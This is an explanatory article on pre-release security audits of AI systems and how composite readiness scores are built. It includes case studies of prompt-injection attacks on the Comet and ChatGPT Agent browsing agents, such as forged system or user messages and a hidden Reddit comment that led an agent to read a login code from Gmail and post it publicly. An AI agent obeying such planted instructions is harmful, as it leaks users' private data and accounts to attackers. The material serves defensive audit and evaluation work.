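# Security audits of AI systems before release, and readiness scores built from their findings

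## What is examined before release, and how a score is made

A pre-deployment security audit is a structured examination of an AI system, before users get it, for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The developer's own security staff or an outside firm under contract may do the work. Each weakness that the auditors report is called a finding, and it normally comes with evidence and a severity rating, which describes how bad the weakness would be if somebody exploited it. A long list of findings is hard to compare with last month's list or a rival product's. A composite readiness score is meant to make comparison easier by combining several measurements into one number or grade, which is used to inform the decision to release.

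Auditors examine the whole system, which includes the model, application code, stored documents, user accounts and connections to other services. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. When the model can also take actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code runner, the system is an agent, and a successful attack may make it delete a file or send an email.

An audit overlaps with a penetration test, and people often use the two terms loosely. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes penetration testing as real attacks on real systems with the tools that actual attackers use. Most such tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one would alone. An audit may include a penetration test, but auditors also read design documents, settings and permission lists that no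 attack in the test touches. Souppaya and Scarfone's (2008) NIST guide to security testing gives two purposes for technical tests, finding vulnerabilities and verifying compliance with a policy, and an audit commonly serves both.

Unlike a security audit, a capability evaluation measures what the model can do, such as whether it can write a working exploit. A model may be very good at attacking other systems but poorly defended itself. In certification, an independent body confirms that an organisation meets a published standard. Bhaladhare (2026), in *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first international certification standard for AI management systems. The standard covers how an organisation runs its AI work, and Bhaladhare finds its coverage of LLM-specific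 attacks limited. A certified company could still release a product that an attacker can take over through a hostile web page.

### The layers of a system

At the model level, auditors most often have prompt injection in mind, an attack in which someone places text in what the model reads and the model follows the instructions in it. It works because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the system fetches all reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell commands from other content. For example, a web page might contain text, invisible to human readers, that tells a browsing agent to forward the user's latest email. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines prompt injection more broadly, also counting a legitimate user's input if it changes the model's behaviour in ways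 the developer did not intend. One check at this level is an extraction test, in which the auditor tries to make the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from the developer, which may contain business logic or even passwords for other services.

The application code is ordinary software, and much of the work of auditing it is the same as for any other software. An auditor checks whether the code treats the model's output as untrusted. If the application inserts an answer into a web page without sanitizing it, an attacker who can steer the model can plant a script that runs in another user's browser.

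The auditor compares what each tool can do, and what it has permission to do, with what the task needs. An assistant that summarises mail has to read mail. If its access key also lets it send and delete messages, the auditor records that as a finding, even if nobody has yet managed to misuse it. Security practitioners call this weakness excessive agency, and Infosecurity Magazine traces it to too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy.

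Many systems search a collection of documents before the model answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A vector database usually holds the documents, storing each passage as a list of numbers so that the software can find passages with similar meanings. An auditor checks who can write to that database and whether anyone validates a document before it goes in, since a single poisoned document may reach every user whose question retrieves it.

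Audits also cover infrastructure and suppliers. Bhaladhare's checklist requires limits on requests per user, quotas on the amount of text, cost alerts and timeouts, because an attacker can exhaust a budget or block a service by sending long inputs. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework that sets out desired outcomes, addresses suppliers in item Map 4.2. Under this item, an organisation identifies and documents its internal risk controls for components, including third-party AI technology. An auditor can ask to see that document for the model's supplier.

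The last area examined is the organisation's own controls. One of Bhaladhare's audit questions is who holds the title of AI model owner or AI risk officer, and whether the auditor can see the chart that defines that person's authority. If nobody can produce the chart, the auditor records its absence as the finding.

### The order of work

The auditor and the developer first set the scope, which specifies the version of the system, the accounts and the attacks that the audit will cover. In a bulletin on security testing, NIST (2008) describes rules of engagement, the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a test starts. The auditor and developer then draw up a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what that person can reach and what they want. An anonymous author of web pages and a dishonest employee have different access, so a system can withstand one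 but not the other. The score does not reflect anything outside the scope, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell what was left out.

Testers usually measure attacks on a model by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim. If 6 of 100 injected messages make an agent forward email, the rate is 6%. The rate depends on which attacks the testers choose and what they count as success, so rates from different tests are seldom comparable. It also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. A small test can also miss a weakness. If the true rate is 3%, all 100 attempts in a test will fail about one time in twenty.

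The auditors then rate the severity of each finding. For conventional software, the common scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates one vulnerability from 0 to 10. An assessor answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and what the attacker would gain, and a published method converts the answers into a number. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the severity bands for recent versions: low up to 3.9, medium from 4.0, high from 7.0 and critical from 9.0. The current version, 4.0, dates from November 2023, according to NVD.

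The same database carries the warning that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". Its staff fill in only the base metrics, which describe the innate characteristics of a flaw, and do not assess how actively attackers are using it or how much a particular organisation would suffer. When a vendor announces a vulnerability but withholds all the details, the staff assume the worst and assign 10.0, so a 10.0 can reflect missing information rather than a flaw known to be severe.

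Prompt injection fits the scale badly because an injection works some fraction of the time, while a conventional exploit usually either works on a given version or does not. The harm from an injection also depends largely on which tools the model can use. OWASP, a security non-profit, has its own severity formula for AI agents. An audit of an AI system therefore tends to produce severities for flaws in the code, success rates for attacks on the model, and a yes or no for the documents.

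The auditors report their findings, and careful auditors also record what they did not test. NIST's framework explicitly calls for organisations to document the risks that they will not or cannot measure. The developer then chooses which findings to fix, and the auditor checks in a fix review whether the repairs hold. This check is especially important for prompt injection, where a patch may block the exact wording in the report but let a paraphrase through. Somebody then decides whether to release the system. By NIST's standard, the remaining risk should not exceed the organisation's risk tolerance, which the organisation sets itself. NIST also wants internal experts who did not build the system, or independent assessors, to take part in regular assessments.

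### The lists auditors work from

The best-known list of LLM risks comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026. The order, as SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives it, is:

1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
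5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing resources)
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Hundreds of security experts contributed to the list, and OWASP (2026) reports that the project also drew on thousands of real incidents. The two kinds of evidence disagree about the top entry, prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine reports would not make the list on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes the low count to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners overrated the danger, and the count alone cannot show which explanation is right. The ranking of excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is better supported. In OWASP's announcement, Michael Bargury of the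 security company Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly.

OWASP's advice on prompt injection tells developers to assume that the model will eventually obey the wrong instructions, and to limit what it can do when that happens. On that view, a low attack success rate is welcome, but an auditor learns more from checking what the model is permitted to do. OWASP's list of risks also covers more than a security audit in the strict sense. Its seventh entry, misinformation, includes cases in which a model is wrong without having been attacked.

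NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, applies to AI of every kind, and describes outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Bhaladhare counts 72 subcategories. Only one, Measure 2.7, is devoted to security. It calls for organisations to evaluate and document the system's security and resilience, but specifies neither a method nor a passing mark. NIST states that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist". *AI RMF 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress, following a White House plan of July 2025 that told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST has also issued a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI, which it wants organisations to use alongside the framework, according to KPMG's *NIST Draft Cybersecurity Framework for AI* (2026).

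Bhaladhare compared the two lists while turning such documents into questions that an auditor can ask. Three categories in OWASP's 2025 edition had no dedicated subcategory in the NIST framework: system prompt leakage, vector and embedding weaknesses, and unbounded consumption. The thesis attributes this mostly to timing, since NIST published its framework in January 2023, before document retrieval and prompt extraction were common concerns. Bhaladhare filled each gap with a composite control, a new requirement that joins two existing subcategories. For vector databases, for example, the thesis combines Map 4.2 on component controls with Measure 2.7 on security to create a duty to restrict access, validate documents and watch for odd retrieval patterns.

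The finding is useful but easy to overstate. Measure 2.7 is broad enough to cover all three risks, although it names neither them nor prompt injection. The framework lacks detail nearly everywhere. One of the pairings also rests on a doubtful reading. Bhaladhare takes Govern 4.3 to concern outside parties and third-party risk, but NIST's wording there is about practices that enable testing, incident identification and information sharing. Even so, an organisation could work through the NIST framework line by line without ever trying to extract its own system prompt. The gap is no less pressing in the newer OWASP edition, where unbounded consumption has moved up from tenth place to sixth.

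### From findings to one number

Turning findings into a score takes five steps. Someone rates each item, normalises the ratings to a common scale, weights them, combines them, and compares the result with a threshold. Each step involves a choice that the audit does not determine.

Bhaladhare's scheme illustrates the first of these choices. It has 30 controls in six domains, and each control receives 0 to 5 points according to the evidence that the organisation can produce. For adversarial testing, a spoken assurance earns 1, a single informal exercise 2, and a formal policy with documented test cases 3. To reach 4, the organisation must also track a figure such as the injection success rate over time, review it on a schedule and link it to repairs. The scheme sets no maximum rate at that level, so a team that met these requirements could earn 4 even if 40% of injections succeeded.

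Ratings also vary with the rater. Bhaladhare had two people score the same 90 items using invented evidence for three fictional companies, and they agreed on 65 (72.2%). An LLM scoring the same items came within half a point of the human consensus on 73 of them. Both people had seen the expected score ranges beforehand, so agreement on real, messier evidence may well be lower.

Normalising puts unlike measurements on one scale, commonly 0 to 100, where higher is better. An attack success rate of 6% might become 94, a maturity rating of 3 out of 5 might become 60, and a worst open flaw of CVSS 7.5 might become 25. The three results still do not share a unit. Nobody has shown that a rise from 60 to 70 in the documentation score matters as much as a rise from 25 to 35 in the software-flaw score, but a formula that adds the scores treats the two rises as equal.

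Weights then set how much each part counts, and choosing equal weights is also a judgement. Bhaladhare's overall percentage is the sum of all points divided by the maximum, which is 150 when all 30 controls apply. An organisation with full marks on 29 controls and no adversarial testing would therefore score 145 out of 150, or 96.7%.

How a score combines its dimensions, the parts measured separately, matters most when a system is strong in most of them and weak in one. For example, a hypothetical agent might score 95 on governance, 90 on privacy, 90 on infrastructure, and 20 on resistance to prompt injection, while a second system has middling scores on all four. The threshold for release is 70.

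| Rule | 95, 90, 90, 20 | 74, 74, 74, 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 73.75 | 73.75 |
| Geometric mean | 62.6 | 73.7 |
| Minimum | 20 | 73 |
| Hard block on any dimension below 50 | release stops | no block |

The arithmetic mean of the four values is 295 / 4 = 73.75 for both systems, so both pass, although an attacker would find one of them far easier to subvert. The mean allows compensation, which means that strength on one dimension makes up for weakness on another. Raising injection resistance from 20 to 30 adds 2.5 points to the mean, and so does raising privacy from 90 to 100, so a team under deadline will probably pick whichever takes less work.

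Changing the weights can reverse the verdict even if the system stays the same. If injection resistance counts for 40% and the other three dimensions for 20% each, the mean falls to 63. The agent drops below the threshold of 70 once injection resistance carries a little over 30% of the weight. Someone who knows the measurements before setting the weights can often choose the outcome.

The geometric mean multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root. The product of 95, 90, 90 and 20 is 15,390,000, and its fourth root is about 62.6. High values can still offset a low one, but less fully. Raising the 20 to 30 lifts the score to about 69.3, while raising privacy from 90 to 100 lifts it only to about 64.3. A zero on any dimension makes the whole score zero. That may be appropriate for a total failure of security, but it is awkward if a zero only means that the organisation submitted no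 evidence.

With the minimum, high scores on some dimensions cannot offset a low score on another. The agent scores 20, the same as a system that scored 20 on everything, so progress outside the weakest dimension does not change the score. The minimum is also the most exposed to measurement error, because one badly designed test can set the entire score.

A hard block is a rule that prevents release when a named condition is met, whatever the total. If the condition is any dimension below 50, the agent's 20 blocks release despite its mean of 73.75. Checking the minimum against a threshold of 50 would give the same verdict, but a block can be used alongside an average, which remains available for other uses, such as tracking progress from one audit to the next. The average also catches failures that the block misses, such as a system that scores 51 on every dimension and so falls below the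 threshold of 70.

A drop of one point, from 50 to 49, is enough to block a release, but few tests are that precise. Whether a block applies also depends on how the designer divides the dimensions. If the scheme averaged the 20 for injection with a 90 for resistance to password theft in a single attack resistance dimension, that dimension would score 55 and would not trigger the block.

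## Testing browsing agents: Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Agent

A browsing agent reads pages written by strangers while it has access to its user's accounts, so prompt injection is more dangerous for it than for an ordinary chatbot. In July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released a browsing agent called Comet, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent. Both products had outside testing before release, but outsiders still found serious weaknesses in them soon afterwards.

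### The Comet audit

Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The assistant can read the open page and the browsing history, and it can operate the browser much as a person would. Before the launch, Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack these features. The audit took place in April 2025, and Trail of Bits published its account, *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*, in February 2026.

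The testers first built a threat model using TRAIL, the firm's own method. They divided Comet into two trust zones, each a group of components that get the same degree of trust. One was the user's machine, with its browser profiles, cookies and browsing data. The other was Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The testers then looked for the assistant's tools that carry data between the zones, such as those that fetch a web address, control the browser or search the history. Cookies keep the user logged in to websites, so when the assistant opens one of those sites, it sees what the user would see. An attacker who can steer the assistant can therefore try to move private data out of a logged-in session.

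Every exploit Trail of Bits describes targeted the user's Gmail messages. The company does not argue for that choice, but it fits the threat model. Many people stay logged in to their mail all day, and browsers normally stop one website from reading another's pages. Mailboxes also receive login codes and password resets for other services. Extracting mail is much stronger evidence of a vulnerability than getting a model to produce an odd sentence, because it demonstrates a complete route from a stranger's web page, through the user's login, to the attacker's server.

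In every test, the user opened a page controlled by the attacker and asked the assistant for a summary. The testers used four techniques: instructions that supposedly explained how to summarise the page, invented security checks that the assistant supposedly had to pass, text formatted to look like system instructions, and text formatted to look like a message from the user. All four relied on the assistant accepting the page's own claims about who was speaking or what the task required. A page has no authority to impose security checks or to issue instructions as the system or the user. Summarisation instructions are harder to rule out, because the user did ask for a summary and ordinary pages contain many legitimate directions, such as a link to the next part of an article.

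The testers built five exploits from these techniques. Most sent the assistant to an address on the attacker's site that redirected to Gmail. The address had no visible connection to mail, but the assistant could follow it, copy whatever it found there and send it to the attacker. In another exploit, a forged user message on one page authorised the assistant to share personal information with the attacker's site, and instructions on a second page relied on that permission. Trail of Bits likens this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder turns limited access into wider access.

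One exploit worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled words in a fake system warning. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had tested only the corrected version, the assistant would have passed, even though an almost identical warning worked.

Trail of Bits drew five recommendations for anyone who builds AI into a product:

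1. Map the trust boundaries and data flows, with AI-specific risks in mind, from the start.
2. Treat system instructions, user input and outside content as separate levels of trust.
3. Attack the system regularly with a library of injection techniques, including multistep ones.
4. Give the agent only the permissions that its main task needs.
5. Validate, sanitise and monitor what goes into the model, as with any other untrusted input.

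Separating the levels of trust is the hardest of these measures to carry out, because the model receives trusted and untrusted content alike as text. OWASP also advises limiting permissions, but this has a commercial cost for a browser company, because an assistant that can handle the user's mail is part of what the company sells.

In the same account, Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, says that Trail of Bits' approach "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch" and that its threat modelling now informs Perplexity's continuing tests. Trail of Bits describes how the attacks worked but gives no severity ratings, success rates or fix review results, so a reader could not compute a readiness score from the account or check how far the repairs went.

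### What Brave found after the launch

Brave, which makes a competing browser, was developing its own browsing agent when its staff examined Comet for comparison. On 25 July 2025, within weeks of Comet's launch, they reported a vulnerability to Perplexity. Chaikin and Sahib explain in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's instructions.

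In the demonstration, the attacker hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. The user opened the discussion and clicked the button to summarize it. With no further action from the user, the assistant looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's account page and started a new login, which caused Perplexity to send a one-time code. The assistant read the code in the user's Gmail and posted it, along with the email address, as a reply to the Reddit comment. The attacker could then use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

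These attacks overlap considerably with those in the April audit. Both sets began with a request for a summary, reached into Gmail, and worked because the assistant treated outside text as instructions. Trail of Bits' exploits started from a page the attacker controlled and sent the user's mail to the attacker's server, whereas Brave's needed only a comment on somebody else's website and sent the data out in a public reply.

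The audit had therefore covered the underlying weakness, and any changes Perplexity made between April and July did not remove it. This does not mean that the auditors did poor work or that Perplexity ignored them. Polley's statement could be true of all five exploits even if a differently worded attack still succeeded. The product had also changed in the meantime, and a new model, prompt or feature may allow an attack that an earlier build blocked. It is also unclear from the published account whether the testers tried placing text in user comments. Running the April exploits against the July version would have shown whether a repair had failed or a new weakness had appeared, but neither Trail of Bits nor Brave reports such a test.

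According to Brave's timeline, Perplexity put in a first fix on 27 July, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. The vulnerability appeared to be patched on 13 August, and Brave published its account on 20 August. Brave later added that further testing had shown the attack was still not fully mitigated, and that it had reported the problem again. But Perplexity's head of communications said the vulnerability was fixed, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. Both may be right if Perplexity meant the particular exploit and Brave meant the kind of attack. Anyone designing a score that subtracts points for open findings would need to decide which of the two to count. A score calculated on 13 August could have given credit for a fix that later testing showed was incomplete.

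Security companies found more routes into Comet over the following months. *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers* (Schneier, 2025) reports LayerX's finding that an attacker could put the instructions in a web address, so that a user only had to follow a link. The programmer Simon Willison reports on his weblog that Brave found the model could also read text too faint for a person to see in a screenshot. An audit that tested only page text would have missed both routes. In October another security company, ActiveFence, reported in *Perplexing* (2025) that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links. According to a later note in that report, Perplexity reassessed the vulnerability and raised its classification, which would have increased a count of severe findings even though the software had not changed.

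Perplexity's longer-term answer was a detector, described in *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper written with Purdue University and co-authored by Polley. The design treats all web content as untrusted, and the detector scans what the agent's tools return before the main model reads it. On the researchers' own test pages, it achieved an F1 score of 90.4%, a measure that combines the share of injections it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. The researchers also compared many detection models, which on average did much better with injections in hidden parts of a page than with ones blended into its visible text. The security company Lasso said it got past BrowseSafe in 36% of cases within hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. Lasso used different attacks, so the two percentages do not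 contradict each other, but the gap is a reason not to treat a benchmark result as a forecast.

Perplexity's newest research, *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), shows that injections succeed far more often when the attacker can adapt. The team collected injections, mostly from real websites, and tried them on seven models acting as agents in a sandbox, with 1,024 tasks for each model. Replayed word for word, the injections succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks. When an automated attacker could study each failure and revise the text, for up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate rose to 30.66% against the most resistant model and 95.41% against the least resistant. The tests did not run Comet with all its defences in place, so the rates are weak evidence about Comet itself. They do show that an auditor who checks a fix only by replaying the original attack can miss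 revised versions that still work.

In the same study, in 74.15% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, that model had correctly flagged the same page as an attack when asked to classify it. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave safely during a task.

### ChatGPT Agent before and after release

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025. It has a browser that runs on a remote computer, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the launch, reports that several cybersecurity organisations attacked the product with prompt injections during its development. OpenAI withheld the details to avoid helping attackers, but published how often the model resisted injections in four of its own tests. It also published results for Operator, its earlier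 browsing agent, running on the o3 model.

| Share of cases in which the model resisted | ChatGPT Agent | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft, text browser | 99.5% | not given |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 78% | 80% |
| Theft of data the agent must first go and fetch | 67% | 75% |

The test in the last row is closest to the Comet exploits, in which the assistant had to open the mailbox before it could leak anything. ChatGPT Agent failed in a third of cases on that test and did worse than its predecessor, Operator. The difference nearly disappears in the average over the three visual-browser tests, where ChatGPT Agent scores 80.0% and Operator 81.3%. These figures describe the model alone. OpenAI added other defences, including automated monitors, requests for the user's confirmation,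 and a mode that pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user stops watching.

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tested ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (12 September 2025) gives the fullest account. CAISI had early access, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, but it attacked the released version. The vulnerabilities it found are therefore evidence of what remained after OpenAI's pre-release testing, not findings of a pre-deployment audit.

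CAISI found two previously unknown conventional software vulnerabilities. Its team at first thought that the product's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. (CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes this first impression to OpenAI's engineers, but OpenAI's post attributes it to CAISI.) On further analysis, the team found that it could bypass those protections by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, CAISI's term for an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out the attacker's task. Under certain circumstances, an attacker using this combination could have remotely controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session, and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

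The chain succeeded about 50% of the time, and OpenAI says that it fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of the report. The repair was probably this fast because these were ordinary software flaws with standard fixes. The underlying susceptibility to hijacking is harder to fix. Months later OpenAI said that prompt injection was likely to remain a long-term problem, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak* reports. OpenAI does not give the number of trials behind the 50% or say how long the flaws had been in the product before CAISI found them, and neither do the institutes' public statements. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work but refers readers to the companies' posts for the resulting improvements, so the success rate and the repair time rest on OpenAI's word.

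An attacker who can try again will succeed more than 50% of the time, but how much more depends on how independent the attempts are. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports earlier experiments with repeated attempts on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25 attempts at each attack. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the average after 25 would have been practically 100%, so some attacks must have been far less likely to succeed than others. The tasks also differed greatly in harm, from sending an innocuous email to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each task as well as in aggregate.

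UK AISI worked on a different problem, biological misuse, in which the attacker is the user, trying to get dangerous help from the model. From May 2025, its staff tested OpenAI's safeguards against this misuse by looking for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past the safeguards that work for many different requests. The work began before ChatGPT Agent's launch and continued through the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI tested them again.

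This collaboration produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Unlike a real attacker, the testers had models with some guardrails removed and could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitors. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Such access makes weaknesses easier to find, so a raw count of UK AISI's findings would make OpenAI look worse than a company that gave its testers less access.

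### Why separate severities miss a chain

CAISI's discovery exposes a problem with any score built from separately rated findings. OpenAI published no severity ratings for the vulnerabilities, so the ratings here are invented. Suppose an assessor rates each of the two software flaws 2.0 out of 10, because nobody seems able to exploit them, and rates the hijacking weakness 5.0. The total is 9.0. A second product with nine trivial flaws rated 1.0 each has the same total. But only in the first product can an attacker combine the weaknesses to take over a session and impersonate the user, an outcome the same assessor might rate above 9.0 by itself.

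Addition assumes that each flaw contributes its own share of harm whatever else is present. In a chain, the harm depends on the combination.

Rating each weakness separately can also put repairs in the wrong order. Repairing either software flaw breaks the chain completely but takes only 2.0 points off the total. The hijacking weakness looks more urgent at 5.0. But if the hijacking succeeds half the time and both software flaws always work afterward, halving its success rate would still leave the chain working a quarter of the time.

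When the assessor rates each weakness alone, the ratings omit the severity of the chain, so another formula would not have solved the problem. Even a hard block on critical findings would have let the product through, because the highest of the three ratings is 5.0, a medium severity on the CVSS scale. An auditor can account for the chain by recording it as a separate finding, with a severity based on what the attacker gains at the end. A hard block would then work as intended, provided that somebody has found the chain.

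Brave's attack on Comet had a similar structure. One step used a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treated as a different site, where the user's existing login did not apply. This behavior seems minor by itself, but it helped give an attacker control of the account when combined with an assistant that obeyed a Reddit comment and could read the user's mail.

Finding such combinations takes people who can look at the whole system. OpenAI credits CAISI's success to a team with expertise in both conventional cybersecurity and AI agent security. Many organisations have one group test the model and another test the software around it, and a composite score may keep their results in separate dimensions. The ChatGPT Agent attack chain involved both the model and the software, so each group could have reported its own part accurately and still missed the full attack.

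## Two audits of one system: WhatsApp's Private Processing

In the first half of 2025, two security firms audited Private Processing, an AI service that Meta built for WhatsApp. Both published their findings with ratings and repair results, so outsiders have enough detail to compute a score, which the Comet account doesn't allow. The two lists of findings show how much a score can depend on who did the audit.

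### What Private Processing promises

WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the people in a conversation can read them. Summarizing unread group messages, however, requires a large model that runs on Meta's servers and processes unencrypted text. Meta designed Private Processing to let the model process the messages without Meta being able to read them.

The design relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer that even the machine's operator should be unable to inspect. Here, it is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software on a physical host. The host's AMD processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, so the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, cannot read it. The model runs on NVIDIA chips with a similar protection.

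Isolation would not protect the messages much if Meta could load a program that copied them out. Remote attestation guards against this by proving which code is running. The AMD chip takes a measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine, and signs a report that contains it. The user's phone checks the report before it sends any messages. It also requires a transparency proof, a statement signed by the internet company Cloudflare that Meta has put this measurement on record. Attestation proves only that the running code matches the record, so somebody still has to inspect the recorded software for malicious code, which outside researchers can do.

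Another company, Fastly, relays the requests and removes the users' IP addresses. Without those addresses, Meta should not be able to pick out one person's requests and send them to a compromised machine.

The main attacker considered in these audits is a Meta engineer who can reach the host machines, the internal network and the build system, whereas in the Comet audit it was a stranger with a web page. Both firms therefore recorded weaknesses that an audit of an ordinary cloud service might ignore, because the operator of such a service is usually trusted.

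### Two teams and two lists

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the Trail of Bits audit. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the audit between 3 and 28 February 2025: two on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the application code. They read source code, ran the virtual machines under modified hypervisors, and fed malformed input to the interfaces between host and virtual machine. Fix reviews in April and May took another five engineer-days.

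NCC Group, the second firm, spent 115 person-days on its audit in the first half of 2025, a figure that appears to include its retests in April. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists in cryptography, hardware and AI mainly reviewed source code and did some testing on running systems. They assessed the service against seven assurances that Meta had specified, including that an attacker should not be able to target a particular user without trying to compromise the whole service.

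| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 |
| Low | 4 | 14 |
| Informational | 12 | 4 |
| **Total findings** | **28** | **21** |
| Fully repaired | 16 | 16 |
| Partly repaired | 4 | 0 |
| Not repaired | 8 | 5 |

Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on its audit, or 60 days at five days a week. NCC Group spent nearly twice as long but reported fewer findings, none of them high-severity. Read separately, the two reports would give very different impressions of the system.

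### Three severe findings and their repairs

Trail of Bits' finding 13 concerned settings that the measurement did not cover. When the virtual machine started, the host gave it a disk of configuration files. One file set environment variables, which are named values that programs read as they start. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD can make a program load extra code. A Meta engineer could have set this variable and placed malicious code on the same disk, disguised as a transparency proof. The code would have run with full privileges inside the virtual machine and could have leaked users' messages through the logs. The phone would still have accepted the attestation, because the measured software had not changed.

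Meta fixed this by accepting only a predefined list of variable names and restricting their values to short strings of harmless characters. Trail of Bits marked the finding as resolved.

Finding 7 was that a stolen attestation could be reused. Nothing in the attestation report tied it to a particular connection, so an attacker who extracted a virtual machine's private key once could keep impersonating that machine. In the scenario Hess and colleagues describe, Meta engineers buy an ordinary AMD processor and attack it outside Meta's data centres. They carry the key and the attestation report into Meta's network and set up a machine that intercepts users' requests.

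The engineers in this scenario extract the key with an add-on memory device, which the phone's checks did not rule out. Trail of Bits recorded the missing check separately as finding 9 and rated it only informational. As with the ChatGPT Agent chain, a weakness rated mild on its own can be a step in a severe attack. Meta resolved finding 7 by including a random value from the phone in each report, so an old report no longer works.

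The same scenario depended on finding 10, which was that phones accepted attestations from any suitable AMD chip, whether or not Meta owned it. Keys extracted from compromised chips were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. Meta responded by publishing the identities of its authorised machines in an external log. It considers this sufficient for now and plans to check the host cryptographically in a future design. Trail of Bits classed the finding as partly resolved. NCC Group had found the same weakness and marked it as not fixed on 11 April, when Meta was still planning the log.

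### All repaired, or most?

Trail of Bits' summary of its audit, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, opens by saying that Meta patched all of the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. It later says that Meta resolved 16 issues, partly addressed four and left eight unresolved. The findings table in the full report has the same figures, so Meta fully resolved most of the 28 findings (57%).

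Meta fully fixed six of the eight high-severity findings, so "all" is wrong even for these. The other partly fixed one, finding 18, was that outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine's software from its source code, which would make it hard for them to notice if an engineer had slipped in a small malicious change. Meta has since automated its builds and keeps evidence of which source each program came from, but says it is still working towards builds that outsiders can reproduce.

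The eight unresolved findings were all rated low severity or informational, and Meta gave reasons for leaving them. The full report's executive summary says Meta resolved one of them, finding 19, but the findings table and the detailed entry mark it as unresolved. The detailed entry is the better evidence because it includes Meta's explanation of why other controls limit the risk for now. Someone who entered results into a scoring tool from the executive summary would wrongly record finding 19 as resolved.

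Meta fixed 16 of the 21 findings in NCC Group's audit, or 76%. It formally accepted the risk of four others, and the weakness involving AMD chips remained open. None of these five was rated above low.

### What both firms found

Judging from the descriptions in the two reports, both firms clearly found seven of the same weaknesses. Neither firm announced this overlap.

| Weakness | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
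|---|---|---|
| Phones got the encryption keys for relayed requests from Meta, which could single out a user with a special key | medium | medium |
| Phones did not check the claimed firmware version against AMD's certificate | high | low |
| Phones accepted attestations from AMD chips that Meta did not own | high | low |
| The measurement did not cover a file of settings | high | low |
| Nothing checked which log or service a transparency proof belonged to | high | low |
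| The length of an encrypted reply could reveal information | low | informational |
| Transparency proofs did not expire | informational | medium |

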